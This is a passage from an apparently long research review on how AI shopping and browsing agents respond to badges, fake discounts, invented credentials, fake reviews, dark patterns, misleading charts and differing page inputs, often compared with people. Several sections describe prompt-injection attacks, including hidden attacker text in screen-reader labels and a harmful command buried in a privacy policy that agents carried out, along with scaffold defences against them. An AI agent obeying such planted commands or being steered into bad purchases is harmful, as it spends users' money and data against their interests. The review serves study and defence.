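Much of this influence depends on the agent not knowing the user's tastes, as in most of these experiments, where it had to choose the "best" or a "good" product. Cherep and colleagues also gave six models a short description of the user. When the user was described as distrusting expert recommendations, the effect of the cues almost disappeared, and in some cases it reversed, but ratings and prices still mattered. When the user was described as having a tight budget, price became the main influence.

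Similarly, when Allouah and colleagues told agents to prioritize price and ignore position, the agents became much more sensitive to price, and the "Overall Pick" badge lost much of its value. The agents still showed some preference for particular positions.

These results are encouraging because a single sentence from the user can reduce a badge's influence more than any amount of step-by-step reasoning did in the basket game. They also suggest that an agent's response to a badge is different from a human habit, which a person can't switch off by deciding to care about the price. The agent seems to use whatever is on the page when the user hasn't said what matters, and relies on it much less when the user has.

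But when given a stated preference, the agents ignored almost everything else. A person who says she is on a tight budget would still pay a dollar more for a much better product, whereas the agents largely considered only price. When the description said that the user highly valued expert recommendations, the agents chose the product with the cue almost every time and gave little weight to its price or rating. That user probably wanted the agent to look for good advice, but the cue was just a single line added under the product's title.

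## Do agents believe what sellers tell them?

A best-seller badge is a reasonable guide only if the product really sells well. In most experiments on badges and endorsements, the researchers wrote the label and the agent could not check whether it was true. Real sellers write their own labels, and some of them lie. Agents vary in how well they resist false claims. In one experiment, the best models almost completely ignored invented awards, while in another, eight of nine models sometimes bought a fake bargain. People are often fooled too, but researchers have rarely tested both on the same false claims.

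(Whether a language model "believes" anything is a question for philosophers. Here an agent believes a claim if it chooses as though the claim were true.)

### Why is a claim hard to check?

The seller writes the product page, including the title, the description and the old price shown beside the new one. On some sites, the seller also picks which reviews appear. The scaffold passes all this to the model along with the user's request, and for a simple shopping task it is most of the evidence the model has. The model's training data may indicate roughly what kettles cost, but it won't include what this shop charged for this kettle last month.

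Suppose the page for the Swift kettle makes four claims. To check any of them, the agent has to go somewhere else.

| Claim | What would check it |
|---|---|
| "Was £69.99, now £34.99" | The shop's past prices, or the price in other shops |
| "4.8 stars from 2,300 reviews" | Reviews on a site the seller doesn't control |
| A safety certifier's seal | The certifier's own register |
| "Kettle of the Year" | The list of winners, if the award exists |

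An agent with a browser could make all of these checks, but each one takes several steps, and a request to buy a kettle doesn't include any of them. If the agent skips them, it finishes sooner and, as far as it can tell, does the job just as well.

There is some evidence that agents limit how much they check. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a simulated shop in which Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested eight models. The agents were less likely to pick the lowest unit price when the request was vague and inspecting a product's details carried an artificial cost. Working out a unit price requires only accurate figures and a division. An agent that skips looking up those figures to avoid the cost seems unlikely to search another site for a list of past award winners.

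### A fake deal, 6,156 times

The most direct test of whether agents fall for a false bargain comes from a practitioner, Manic (2026). In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, nine models made a total of 6,156 Christmas shopping trips and bought an obviously fake deal on 37% of them. Claude Opus was the only model that never bought it.

Claude Opus made no bad purchases, so if each model made the same number of trips, the other eight must have made bad purchases on an average of about 42% of theirs. That average could include one model at 10% and another at 80%. Most users have one agent, so the pooled figure doesn't measure their own risk.

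With this many trips, chance could shift the 37% by only about a percentage point in either direction. But the figure applies only to these models and this deal. A fake deal with a smaller discount might fool more of them, and a cruder fake might fool none.

The experiment also had no human shoppers, so "obviously" is the experimenter's own judgement. Some people buy obviously fake deals too, since otherwise nobody would make them. Without knowing how many people would have bought this one, we cannot tell whether 37% is better or worse than human performance.

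Claude Opus's perfect score also doesn't show how it passed. It may have recognised the fake, or it may have happened to avoid it because of some habit, such as sticking to familiar sellers. The same doubt applies to the agents that bought paperclips without a countdown.

### Reduced from what?

A false crossed-out price is probably the easiest lie for a seller to tell, since it only takes typing a number. Cuvin and colleagues describe an agent that preferred a "reduced" item to another that cost the same.

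The preference can be reasonable. A kettle that normally sells for £70 is probably better made than one that normally sells for £35, so if both cost £35 today, the first is the better buy. People reason this way too, and shops were crossing out prices long before AI agents existed. But the inference depends on the old price being real, and the agent's only evidence for that is the seller's claim.

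In one real scam, ChatGPT repeated a number the shop had made up. The security company F-Secure described to ChatGPT a sweater it had seen in an advertisement on a news site. ChatGPT found the shop and reported that the sweater cost $59.99, down from $199, in a "70% OFF RETIREMENT SALE", with six left in stock. The percentage matches the two prices, but a shopper can verify little else from the shop's own figures. ChatGPT also mentioned some negative reviews and recommended paying by credit card.

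F-Secure treats this as a failure, and it largely was. ChatGPT found reasons for doubt but gave them less weight than the shop's story. Its credit card advice was good, though, and the bad reviews it found were the kind of outside evidence an agent needs.

The British consumer organisation Which? had a better experience when it tried AI tools on Black Friday offers. In Which?'s *Can you get a good deal using AI this Black Friday?*, the testers asked one tool whether £117 was a good price for a Tefal product, and it correctly told them they could pay less. Their question was about the price, so answering it meant comparing. The F-Secure question was about a sweater. Two anecdotes can't establish much, but they suggest that a chatbot may need an explicit question about the price before it looks past the seller's version. (Which? also found the tools' price information haphazard, and one tool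 quoted a deal in US dollars.)

False discounts do more harm when they lead an agent to a worse product. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the 16 mock sites, tested for this in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* One product met every requirement in the shopper's request, and each of the others missed exactly one, such as the material or the colour. The researchers then gave one of the inferior products a false claim, such as "Flash Sale: 90% OFF", more than 10,000 sales in the past month, or a prestigious brand name that a model had made up.

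The researchers deliberately kept the gap in quality small, because a label rarely changes the choice when one option is much better. They ran similar tests with job applicants and academic papers. Across the three settings, the additions often swayed models including Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, even though the models could reason well enough to identify the best option.

The agents' mistake was believing the 90% discount was real. Plenty of people would give up a preferred colour for a genuine discount that large, and they wouldn't be foolish to do so. The invented brand is a more interesting comparison with people. A shopper who has never heard of a "famous" brand has some reason to be suspicious, and a model should have more reason, because it has read about far more brands than any shopper.

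### Invented awards at a Mexican restaurant

Microsoft researchers ran the most detailed test of false credentials in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). They simulated a market in which customers' agents deal with agents that represent restaurants or building contractors. The customer's agent searches a directory, exchanges messages with businesses, receives their proposals and pays one business, all without using web pages.

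In some runs a business added false or manipulative material to its description.

| Tactic | Examples for a restaurant |
|---|---|
| Invented credentials | A Michelin Guide listing, a James Beard award nomination |
| Invented popularity | "50,000+ satisfied customers", a made-up review |
| Fear of competitors | Reports of contamination at restaurants nearby |

The researchers also tried prompt injection, which was the tactic that most often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

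Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no response to any of the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded almost as little to the ordinary lies, and a business that used them typically averaged less than one payment out of a possible three. GPT-4o and two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and the small Qwen3-4B, paid manipulative businesses more. Invented credentials and popularity worked particularly well on the two open models.

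The stronger models' resistance is less reassuring than it looks, because the task made resisting fairly easy. Each agent had to find the lowest-priced business that offered certain dishes and amenities, such as outdoor seating. A Michelin listing is irrelevant to those criteria, so an agent could ignore a false claim to one just by following its instructions, and would presumably have ignored a true claim too. None of the ordinary tactics involved lying about the menu, the price or the seating.

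That may be why strong models did well here while most of the models in the Christmas shopping test did badly. A fake deal is a lie about the price, which is what a bargain-hunting agent looks for. If so, the subject of a lie matters more than how brazen it is, and a restaurant that falsely promised outdoor seating would have done much better than one that invented an award. The researchers didn't test this, so this explanation for the difference between the two experiments is a guess.

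Claims about safety are harder to set aside, because few users would risk food poisoning for a cheap meal. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that fabricated reviews steered all six models they tested and several commercial browser agents. Most of the effect disappeared when the agent's instructions required independent support for a safety claim. A cautious person might also avoid a restaurant after one frightening review, but the experiment included no human diners, so it doesn't show how many would.

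The remedy is encouraging because it needed no retraining. The models could evidently treat an unsupported claim with suspicion when asked. But it worked against a dishonest seller who hadn't anticipated it, and a seller who knows that agents look for a second source can write that source too.

### The price of a bigger number

Some claims are nearly impossible for a shopper to check, such as how many customers have bought a product. Buecheler and colleagues estimated the dollar value of several such claims. The results below are for GPT-4o and a $100 pair of headphones.

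| Sentence in the description | Extra GPT-4o would pay |
|---|---|
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | $1.30 |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | $12.90 |
| "The #1 best-selling model, chosen by over 100,000 customers." | $21.40 |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | $19.80 |

The researchers stipulated that the sentences were true, so this isn't strictly an experiment on lying. But the agent had only the sentence to go on, and a false one would have looked identical. A seller can add two zeros and a superlative for free. The wording changes along with the number, so the effect can't be attributed to the number alone. Claude Sonnet would pay only $8.00 extra for the strongest popularity claim and $1.60 for the claim about experts, partly because it reacted sharply to any price increase, so the low figures don't prove that it doubted the claims.

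When researchers added the label "Recommended by audio experts" to a coffee machine, GPT-4o would pay less than 2% more for it, compared with about 22% more when the experts were from a relevant field. The premium therefore depended on whether the endorsement fit the product, which GPT-4o could assess from the page. It would pay the larger premium even though it couldn't verify that any expert had recommended the machine.

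Sellers who use models to write their descriptions may end up exaggerating without intending to. *Toolflation* (2026) simulated a market in which seller agents competed to sell software tools that collect data from websites. The researchers asked the agents only to compete, but they began tailoring their descriptions to AI buyers, and whichever model ran them, their claims grew beyond what the tools could do. With one model, the exaggeration went so far that buyers ended up choosing by position in the list, whereas the human vendors' original descriptions had served buyers well.

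Ignoring every description is sensible in a market full of inflated ones, but choosing by list position is a poor substitute. Refunds, bad reviews and lost customers help limit inflated claims in real markets, but a short simulation lacks them. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), another simulation of merchant agents, therefore treats made-up product features as a short-term gain for the seller. Its buyers prefer the listing with more attractive features, so an honest merchant starts at a disadvantage.

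### Can anyone spot a fake review?

Customer reviews are supposed to give shoppers information that the seller didn't write. People have traditionally judged reviews by their style. TPT, a public television station in Minnesota, describes savvy shoppers who distrust strange grammar or too much enthusiasm for an ordinary product, such as a toilet seat lid. Style is becoming less reliable as a test because a language model can write a fluent, moderately positive review in seconds. The title of *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) calls fake product reviews "indistinguishable to humans and machines".

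That is one of the few direct comparisons of people and models on false claims, and neither did better. But it tests only detection, and shoppers can protect themselves without detecting individual fakes. Someone who suspects that a third of all reviews are fake, without knowing which third, can give all of them less weight. It is doubtful that shoppers do this. Research on real purchases has repeatedly found that reviews influence what people buy, and TPT reports that 90% of shoppers check them, even though it is widely known that many are untrustworthy.

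An agent can read all 2,300 reviews of a kettle, whereas a person might read six. The extra reading helps if the reviews contain facts, such as ten complaints about a leaking lid that the person might miss. But *ANTIDOTE* (2026) warns that repeated reviews with no product information can distort an agent's ranking. Forty versions of "Amazing, love it!" add almost nothing to the first, yet they take up forty times as much of the prompt. The proposed defence sorts reviews by the factual claims they contain, so that repetition counts for less. A person who stops after six reviews is partly protected from the repetition too, although fake reviews still raise the average rating she sees at the top of the page.

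Review sites ran into this problem long before agents did. Zendel and colleagues note that judging the text alone was not enough, and that detection moved to evidence such as the timing of reviews and coordination between accounts. In data from Yelp, reviewers' behaviour identified suspicious reviews much better than their language did. The site has access to that evidence, but shoppers and shopping agents normally don't.

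In Cuvin and colleagues' experiment, social-proof tactics worked far more often on agents than on people. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the effect on choices, but the category combines testimonials and reviews of doubtful origin with popularity messages, and there is no separate figure for the reviews.

Cuvin and colleagues suspect that the cause is agents' strong tendency to follow instructions. If so, the agents treated "everyone is buying this" as something close to an order and weren't exactly deceived. It seems at least as likely that they believed the claim. A general warning about dark patterns helped more against social proof than against most other tricks, and a warning gives an agent a reason to doubt a claim but doesn't make it less obedient. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the warning was itself an instruction.

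### Seals, certificates and copied shops

The largest gap in this evidence is the lack of tests on counterfeit trust seals. None of these experiments showed a forged security badge or certifier's logo to both people and agents, and the closest substitute is the text about invented credentials in the Microsoft market. Agents might be better than people at spotting forged seals if they checked them. A genuine seal often links to a record on the certifier's site, while a forgery may be just a copied picture. An agent that reads the page's code can see whether there is a link and follow it. People can click too, but presumably few do, since a seal is meant to make checking feel unnecessary.

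Scammers now use AI to produce convincing copies of real stores, and according to CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026), agents often can't tell the difference. In a test, the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about 151 brands: where to buy them, whether they shipped abroad, and what their regional websites were. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that sites that impersonated real retailers, revived defunct ones or sold knock-offs appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

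Of the chatbot answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended shopping there, 34% mentioned it without comment, and only 9% warned against it. The chatbots in this test only answered questions, so the shopper still had a chance to notice something wrong before paying. With an agent that can complete the purchase, the shopper loses that chance unless the agent stops to ask.

It is uncertain how much the human's second look helps. Someone who has bought from a brand before may remember its web address, its usual prices or the fact that it never holds a closing-down sale. But people remember least about small brands, which scam sites most often displaced in the chatbots' answers. General warning signs are also becoming less common. Kathy Stokes, who directs fraud prevention at AARP, an American organisation for older people, argues that AI "takes every red flag out of the equation", including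 bad grammar and missing contact information. Scammers also buy web addresses that human customers might type by mistake.

### Experience against patience

People's best protection may be having been cheated before. A shopper who once paid for a designer watch and received a toy will look harder at the next 70% discount. An agent usually starts each task with no record of the last one, unless its scaffold keeps one, so it can buy from the same bad shop twice. It can still draw on the countless warnings in its training text about scams and offers that are too good to be true. Those warnings may have been enough for Claude Opus, which never fell for the fake deal, but the other eight models' results suggest that they often aren't.

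None of these experiments shows whether human experience works better, because none gave people and agents the same invented discount, false certificate or copied shop. Popularity claims and testimonials were the closest equivalents on the pages both groups saw.

A person might give up after three shops, but an agent could compare a hundred and discover that a "half-price" kettle costs the same everywhere. In the Microsoft market, however, most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many a search returned. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, and it got no better results. When the search returned a hundred restaurants instead of three, the total benefit to customers, meaning the value of what they received minus what they paid, fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

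The agents also accepted the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely took the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model least affected by invented awards, took the first offer every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents were settling for the first acceptable offer instead of comparing offers. An agent that shops this way can resist a fake Michelin listing but still accept a fake sale price, because it never sees other sellers' prices.

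## Do agents see the same page that people see?

An agent can judge only the claims that reach its model, and those depend on whether it works from screenshots or page code. A trick that relies on a faint button or a small label can therefore fool one kind of agent but not another. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the same model avoided pop-ups far more often, but disguised advertisements far less often, when it received page code.

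### What reaches the model

Text and pictures are both common inputs for agents. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 68 popular open-source projects and found that about two thirds could give the model a page as text, about 40% could give it pictures, and some could do both.

| On the page | A person | A screenshot-only agent | A page-code agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, size and contrast | Draw the eye | In the picture | Missing, unless a picture comes with the text |
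| Faint text and buttons | Easy to overlook | Hard to make out | Listed like any others |
| Grouping | Clear at a glance | The model must infer it from the picture | Depends on how the scaffold divides the page |
| Motion | Visible | Frozen | Only as text that differs at the next step |
| Items below the window | Visible after scrolling | Visible after scrolling | Sometimes included from the start |
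| Items behind a pop-up | Covered | Covered | Sometimes still listed and clickable |
| Items only in the code | Invisible | Invisible | Sometimes included |

Suppose a shop has a banner that rotates through three kettle offers. A person who waits sees all three. A screenshot-only agent sees whichever offer was showing when the scaffold took the picture. A page-code agent may receive all three at once, with no sign that the shop presents them one at a time. (This follows from how the inputs work, not from an experiment.)

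Pages also contain text that browsers never display, such as descriptions of buttons for screen readers. In some of their prompt-injection tests, Wu and colleagues put an attacker's instructions in this text. Hidden text matters more for attacks on agents than for ordinary dark patterns, because dark patterns have to influence people, who would not see it.

Two agents that read page code can receive different versions of the same page, because scaffolds also leave out parts of the page. For example, the scaffold Agent-E extracts only the text and elements that seem relevant to the task.

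### A faint close button and a small label

Two kinds of trick on Guo and colleagues' live sites provide the best evidence that these differences affect results. The table shows how often people and agents avoided each. Browser Use receives page code and a screenshot, while the OpenAI and Anthropic agents receive only screenshots.

| | Avoided pop-ups | Avoided disguised advertisements |
|---|---|---|
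| People | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Browser Use with GPT-5 | 100% | 69.0% |
| Browser Use with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.6% | 45.2% |
| Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.1% | 46.7% |
| OpenAI's agent | 65.5% | 83.9% |
| Anthropic's agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.5% | 83.9% |

A typical pop-up had a "Click for details" button and a close button in the top right corner. Anyone who pressed "Click for details" counted as manipulated. On the site of the delivery company UPS, the researchers deliberately made the close button so faint that a model can easily miss it in a screenshot. Browser Use found the button in the page code and drew a box around it in the screenshot, which made it as easy to choose as anything else.

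The failures fit this explanation. People or agents failed on 19 of the pop-up designs, and on 16 of those the only failures were by people, screenshot-only agents or both. But people's results were closer to those of the page-code agents than to those of the screenshot-only agents. People gave in to four of 29 pop-ups, compared with ten for each screenshot-only agent and between none and two for the page-code agents. Experience probably helped, because someone who has closed thousands of pop-ups knows to look in the top right corner even if the cross there is barely visible.

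The disguised advertisements had nearly the opposite effect. On the Starbucks site, the researchers placed a fake button, with "Advertisement" in small type above it, next to the real checkout button. Browser Use drew its box around the fake button and left the word outside. The word was still in the screenshot, but the item the model could select looked like an ordinary checkout button. The screenshot-only agents had no boxes and viewed the screenshot as a whole.

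Guo and colleagues found this explanation by reviewing the failures afterwards, and it fits only some of them. Redrawing the boxes to include the label would test it directly. The model also matters, since GPT-5 avoided 69% of the advertisements with the same kind of boxes. However, each agent had only about 30 encounters, so GPT-5's lead over Gemini and Claude could be partly luck.

The most informative comparison is between the two agents that ran on Claude Sonnet 4, because they shared a model. The one that read page code did 28 percentage points better on pop-ups and 37 points worse on advertisements than the one that saw only screenshots. Neither gap passes the researchers' stricter threshold for multiple comparisons, and the agents' instructions and tools also differed, so the input may not explain the whole difference. The other screenshot-only agent ran on a different company's model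 and had exactly the same two scores as the Claude one, which is some support for the input as an explanation.

Averaging over all nine kinds of trick hides these differences. Claude Sonnet 4 avoided 66.0% of the tricks with page code and 62.4% without it, which makes the input look unimportant.

### The same picture, different choices

Agents that work only from screenshots see nearly the same page as people, except for motion. Even so, people did better than these agents on the pop-ups and worse on the disguised advertisements. A person in a hurry could press a button in the expected place without reading the tiny word above it. A model doesn't skim in the same way, so it may be more likely to notice a label that is legible but easy to overlook.

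Models also have visual preferences that people don't share. In *Seeing Like a Shopper*, Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) showed models pictures of a shelf unit holding 12 products, labeled A to L, and asked which product they would choose. The researchers moved every product through every position and changed the order of the letters, so they could separate a preference for a product from a preference for its position or letter.

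Moving a product from the bottom shelf to the top roughly doubled the odds that Qwen3.8-Flash or GPT-6 Luna would choose it, and more than tripled them for Claude Haiku 5.5. In earlier research with people choosing from photographs of shelves, the same move raised a product's share by only about 12%.

When asked to find a named product, the models were right more than 90% of the time and did about as well on the bottom shelf as on the top, so they hadn't overlooked the lower shelves. Their preference seems to depend on the order of the input rather than on the shelves themselves. When the picture was upside down, Claude and Qwen favoured the physical bottom shelf, which was now at the top of the image. When the four shelves came as separate pictures in random order, both favoured whichever came first. People tend to favour the centre of a display, but none of these three models clearly did.

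The letters labeling the products had an even larger effect. The letter A multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by between 2.3 and 8.8, depending on the model, compared with an average letter in the same position. Shoppers in a real store don't see such letters, but many web agents choose from numbered boxes that the scaffold draws, so those labels could also influence their choices. It isn't clear that they do, because the advantage belonged mostly to the letter A. When the labels ran from M to X, the advantage for M was far smaller, so a box number like 1582 may have no effect.

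These biases mattered much less when the request was specific. When only one product met a stated need, the three models chose it on 90% to 96% of shelves, regardless of its position or letter.

The models responded to the top of a picture several times more strongly than people do, but in other ways their purchases resembled those of real shoppers. Kim and colleagues also had them play customers in a simulated store. A "SPECIAL" sign multiplied purchases of a product by 1.4, in line with the 1.37 to 1.54 that displays achieved at two American retailers. When the models received a household's purchase history, their baskets matched the household's later shopping about as well as its own earlier trips did, though much of that agreement came from the history itself.

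### Who reads the small print?

According to *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), agents give all visible text about the same weight, so dull or faint text can influence them much more than it influences people, who skip most of it.

Chen and colleagues gave six agents and 39 people the same altered web pages, with tasks such as booking travel or filling in forms. In one kind of test, a long privacy policy appeared before the task was finished. It contained a harmful command and a plausible reason for collecting private data. Agents and people both failed often. The researchers think the agents failed because they read the policy and acted on it, while the people failed because they accepted it without much attention.

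This explanation is plausible, but the comparison behind it is rough. An agent failed if it carried out the buried command, while a person failed by accepting the policy and then entering private information the task didn't require. For some of the other tricks, the paper's text and its results table give different figures for people, so the size of any gap is uncertain. The paper also describes all its agents as working from screenshots, but five of the six ran in Browser Use, which Guo and colleagues found also reads page code. The results therefore can't show how a model treats small print when it sees only a screenshot.

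The buried command is also closer to prompt injection than to an ordinary dark pattern. Still, the difference in reading habits probably applies more widely, and it can help or harm the user. A reader who takes in small print is more exposed to any command it contains, but is also protected by an "Advertisement" label that doesn't help someone who skips it.

### Misleading charts

Li, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* that the visual shape of a chart often fools agents, which suggests that agents don't simply weigh all the text on a page.

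A familiar way to distort a chart is to cut off the bottom of its axis. Suppose one kettle scores 92 out of 100 in a test and another scores 96. If the axis starts at 90, the second bar is three times as tall as the first, although the score is only about 4% higher. The numbers on the axis are correct, so a careful reader can still work out the real difference.

Li and colleagues built 140 pairs of tasks around charts with nine kinds of distortion. In each task, the agent read a chart on a dashboard, chose an action on a form and submitted it. For example, it might decide which region should get priority. The two versions of a task differed only in the chart, which was misleading in one and corrected in the other. Human reviewers checked that readers could still work out the right answer from the misleading chart. The agents received screenshots and a summary of the page's state.

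Across 13 models, average success fell from 77.4% with the corrected charts to 43.2% with the misleading ones. The drop ranged from 16 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 48 for Gemini 3.1 Flash. In 689 cases, a model solved the corrected version but failed the misleading one, and in 616 of these (89%) it chose the wrong action that the distortion favoured. The charts were evidently steering the agents, because confusion alone would have spread the errors more evenly.

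In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 first selected groundwater, the answer that the distorted chart suggested. At the next step, it listed surface water at 41.2% and groundwater at 29.8%, and corrected its selection. Listing the values seems to have helped, though one run isn't enough to tell how often that would work. A general warning about misleading charts raised the average success rate of six models only slightly, from 40.8% to 45.6%.

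Earlier research cited by Li and colleagues shows that distorted charts mislead people too. Their own experiment had no human participants, so it is unclear whether agents are more easily misled than people. The results do show that agents respond to appearances as well as words.

### Does vision help?

Agents given both a page's text and a picture of it did no better than agents given the text alone in the two experiments that compared them.

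Ersoy and colleagues built TrickyArena, a set of four test sites: a shop, a health portal, a streaming service and a news site. They designed 14 dark patterns that they could switch on or off, and tested six agents and three models. With GPT-4o as the model and one pattern switched on at a time, the agents fell for the pattern 41% of the time on average, with rates from 12% for Agent-E to 72% for Skyvern. No people took part, so these figures can't show whether human visitors would have done better or worse.

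Three of the agents could run with or without vision, and all three completed fewer tasks with vision on. Two of them also fell for more dark patterns with it on, while the third, DoBrowser, fell for fewer.

WebArena, one of the two agents that got worse, fell for 14.9% of the patterns in the main test, compared with 31.4% for VisualWebArena, which is the same agent with vision added. The researchers' breakdown of where the increase came from shows that the result is more complicated than these rates suggest.

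| Outcome | Without vision | With vision |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task and avoided the trick | 17.9% | 12.9% |
| Completed the task but fell for the trick | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| Failed the task and fell for the trick | 9.9% | 25.8% |
| Failed the task but avoided the trick | 67.2% | 55.7% |

Almost all of the increase came from runs where the agent also failed its task. The pictures seem to have led it to interact with more of the page, including the tricks, without helping it finish. Both versions were poor at these tasks, so much of their apparent resistance to the tricks came from getting stuck.

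Wu and colleagues tried to remove this problem by pairing each deceptive page with a harmless version that required the same actions. They excluded a run if the agent avoided the trick but couldn't complete the harmless version. They also averaged over seven models. On this measure, deceptive designs worked on Browser Use about equally often with text (37.1%) and vision (36.2%).

The two results may disagree because Ersoy and colleagues' figures mix susceptibility with ability, or because their vision test used only GPT-4o. They may also disagree because vision has opposite effects on different tricks. Wu and colleagues' deceptive pages included both pop-ups and advertisements, and Guo and colleagues' results suggest that the same input can help with one and harm with the other. An average over both could then show no effect even if vision strongly affected each.

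### Changes that a shopper wouldn't notice

A page can become very different for an agent while still looking the same to a person. Ersoy and colleagues made eight variations of a pop-up for a premium subscription. Some mainly changed the code, some mainly changed the appearance, and some changed both. One variation replaced the words on the buttons with pictures of the same words. A person could still read them, but an agent relying on the code would no longer find the text.

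Changes to the code cut Browser Use's task completion rate by 83% of its original value, and its rate of falling for the pop-up by 42%. Changes to the appearance cut completion by only 17% and didn't affect how often it fell for the pop-up. DoBrowser reacted strongly to both. After the visual changes, it never fell for the pop-up or completed the task.

The agents probably fell for the pop-up less often because they couldn't work out what it was. That protects the user from the subscription, but she doesn't get what she asked for. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one pop-up with three runs per variation. Only three of the six agents were informative, because the other three had always failed this task without falling for the pop-up, so the changes couldn't make them fall for it less often.

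Page code can also let an agent click on things that a person can't reach. When a pop-up covers the page, a person has to deal with it before using anything underneath. Ersoy and colleagues watched Browser Use, running without vision, use elements behind open pop-ups without closing them. The agent's task was to retrieve the first sentence of a news article, on a page with a political advertisement at the top. When the advertisement was the only dark pattern, the agent ignored it. When the researchers added three pop-ups that blocked the page, the agent opened several of them at once, clicked on things underneath and eventually pressed "donate now".

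The researchers couldn't tell whether the scaffold had discarded the information that a pop-up was open or the extra code had distracted the model from its task. A human visitor would have found the pop-ups more annoying, but would easily have seen that they were in the way.

### Does the model matter more than the scaffold?

Cuvin and colleagues conclude, on weak evidence, that vulnerability to dark patterns depends mainly on the underlying language model and only a little on the scaffold. If they are right, the differences in input described here matter little.

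They ran four models in the same plain scaffold, and the dark patterns worked between 71% and 79% of the time, a spread they treat as insignificant. Changing the model while keeping the scaffold therefore made little difference. Their other two agents did somewhat better, but each had a different model and a different scaffold, so the cause could be either. They tested no text-only scaffold, because text-only agents often do worse at browsing.

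The results could support the claim if all large language models share the same weakness, so that swapping one for another changes little. But in that case, changing the scaffold should make little difference too. Cuvin and colleagues do report that their screenshot-only agent scored 68.3%, close to the 74.7% average for the agents with numbered boxes. But the difference again varied by trick. The screenshot-only agent had the highest failure rate of all on sneaking, at 86%, and the lowest on forced action, at 46%.

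Wu and colleagues tested the question much more directly by running each of seven models in six scaffolds. The table shows how often deceptive designs worked, averaged over the models.

| Scaffold | What the model receives | Deceptive designs worked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | Text | 23.0% |
| Skyvern 1.0 | Pictures as well | 24.0% |
| Browser Use, vision | Pictures as well | 36.2% |
| Browser Use, text | Text | 37.1% |
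| Skyvern 2.0 | Pictures as well | 42.8% |
| SeeAct | Pictures as well | 54.4% |

Averaged over models, the scaffolds' rates span 31 percentage points. Averaged over scaffolds, the models' rates span 24 points, from 22.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 46.6% for GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues' statistical analysis, which also covers prompt injection and harmful requests from users, found that the model and the scaffold both had significant effects. When every scaffold ran GPT-4o, resistance across all these attacks ranged from 43% in Skyvern 2.0 to 84% in Agent-E. A gap that large is hard to reconcile with Cuvin and colleagues' claim.

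But the table doesn't show that text is safer than pictures, because the scaffolds that supply pictures are spread over almost the whole range. How a scaffold otherwise handles the page and the user's request seems to matter at least as much.

To find out what protects an agent, the researchers changed one part of a scaffold at a time and ran GPT-4o on 100 sampled attacks from web pages. Agent-E had stopped most such attacks while reading the page, so they switched off its filter and gave the model every element. The share stopped at that stage fell only from 57% to 51%, so the filter explains just a small part of Agent-E's advantage.

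Reminding the model of the user's goal made a bigger difference. Skyvern 1.0 normally tells the model to keep to that goal when it plans. Removing this instruction reduced the share of remaining attacks it stopped while planning from 71% to 54%. Agent-E's planner normally works from another component's summary rather than the user's original words. Giving it those words raised the share it stopped while planning from 19% to 44%.

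The benefit of a scaffold also depends on the model inside it. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model on average and Agent-E the most resistant scaffold, but together they resisted only 75% of the attacks. Opus 4.5 in Skyvern 1.0 resisted 92%, the best result of any combination.

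## Who is worse at catching hidden charges, pre-ticked boxes and trick wording?

Tricks that rely on being overlooked or misread work on both people and agents about half the time or more. Agents are probably worse than people at catching pre-ticked boxes and extras slipped into an order. Both do so badly with hidden fees and trick wording that it is hard to say which is worse.

On Guo and colleagues' live sites, buyers avoided these three kinds of trick least often. The last column combines the five agents, using counts calculated from the published rates.

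| Kind of trick | People avoided | Agents avoided, lowest to highest | Five agents combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | 17.6% | 8.3% to 14.7% | 10% |
| Preselection | 44.1% | 13.3% to 36.7% | 25% |
| Trick wording | 46.7% | 34.1% to 52.3% | 45% |

No difference between people and any single agent was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with roughly 30 to 45 encounters each. Combining the five agents makes differences slightly easier to detect, and people then come out 19 percentage points ahead on preselection. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time. This is only weak evidence that agents are worse, because preselection was the largest gap among nine kinds of trick, and comparing nine makes it more likely that at least one large gap will appear by chance. The agents also faced the same pages, so their failures aren't independent.

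People and agents often failed on the same pages. Among the tasks where neither people nor any agent avoided the trick, half involved hidden information, 24% trick wording and 21% preselection.

### Pre-ticked boxes and slipped-in extras

Cuvin and colleagues' results support the hint. Their sneaking category covers pre-ticked add-ons, items the site puts in the basket, and fees that appear at checkout. In one example, the buyer has to find a bouquet for under $30 on a site that pre-ticks premium shipping. Their results differ from Guo and colleagues' for agents in general but are close for this kind of trick. The table shows how often the trick worked.

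| | Preselection, live sites | Sneaking, generated sites |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55.9% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5 | 63.3% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.7% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, screenshots only | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Two teams using different pages and different participants found that these tricks worked on slightly more than half of people and on most agents. Some of the agreement between the columns must be luck, because the scaffolds and exact designs differ. Cuvin and colleagues' human participants did worse on sneaking than on any other category.

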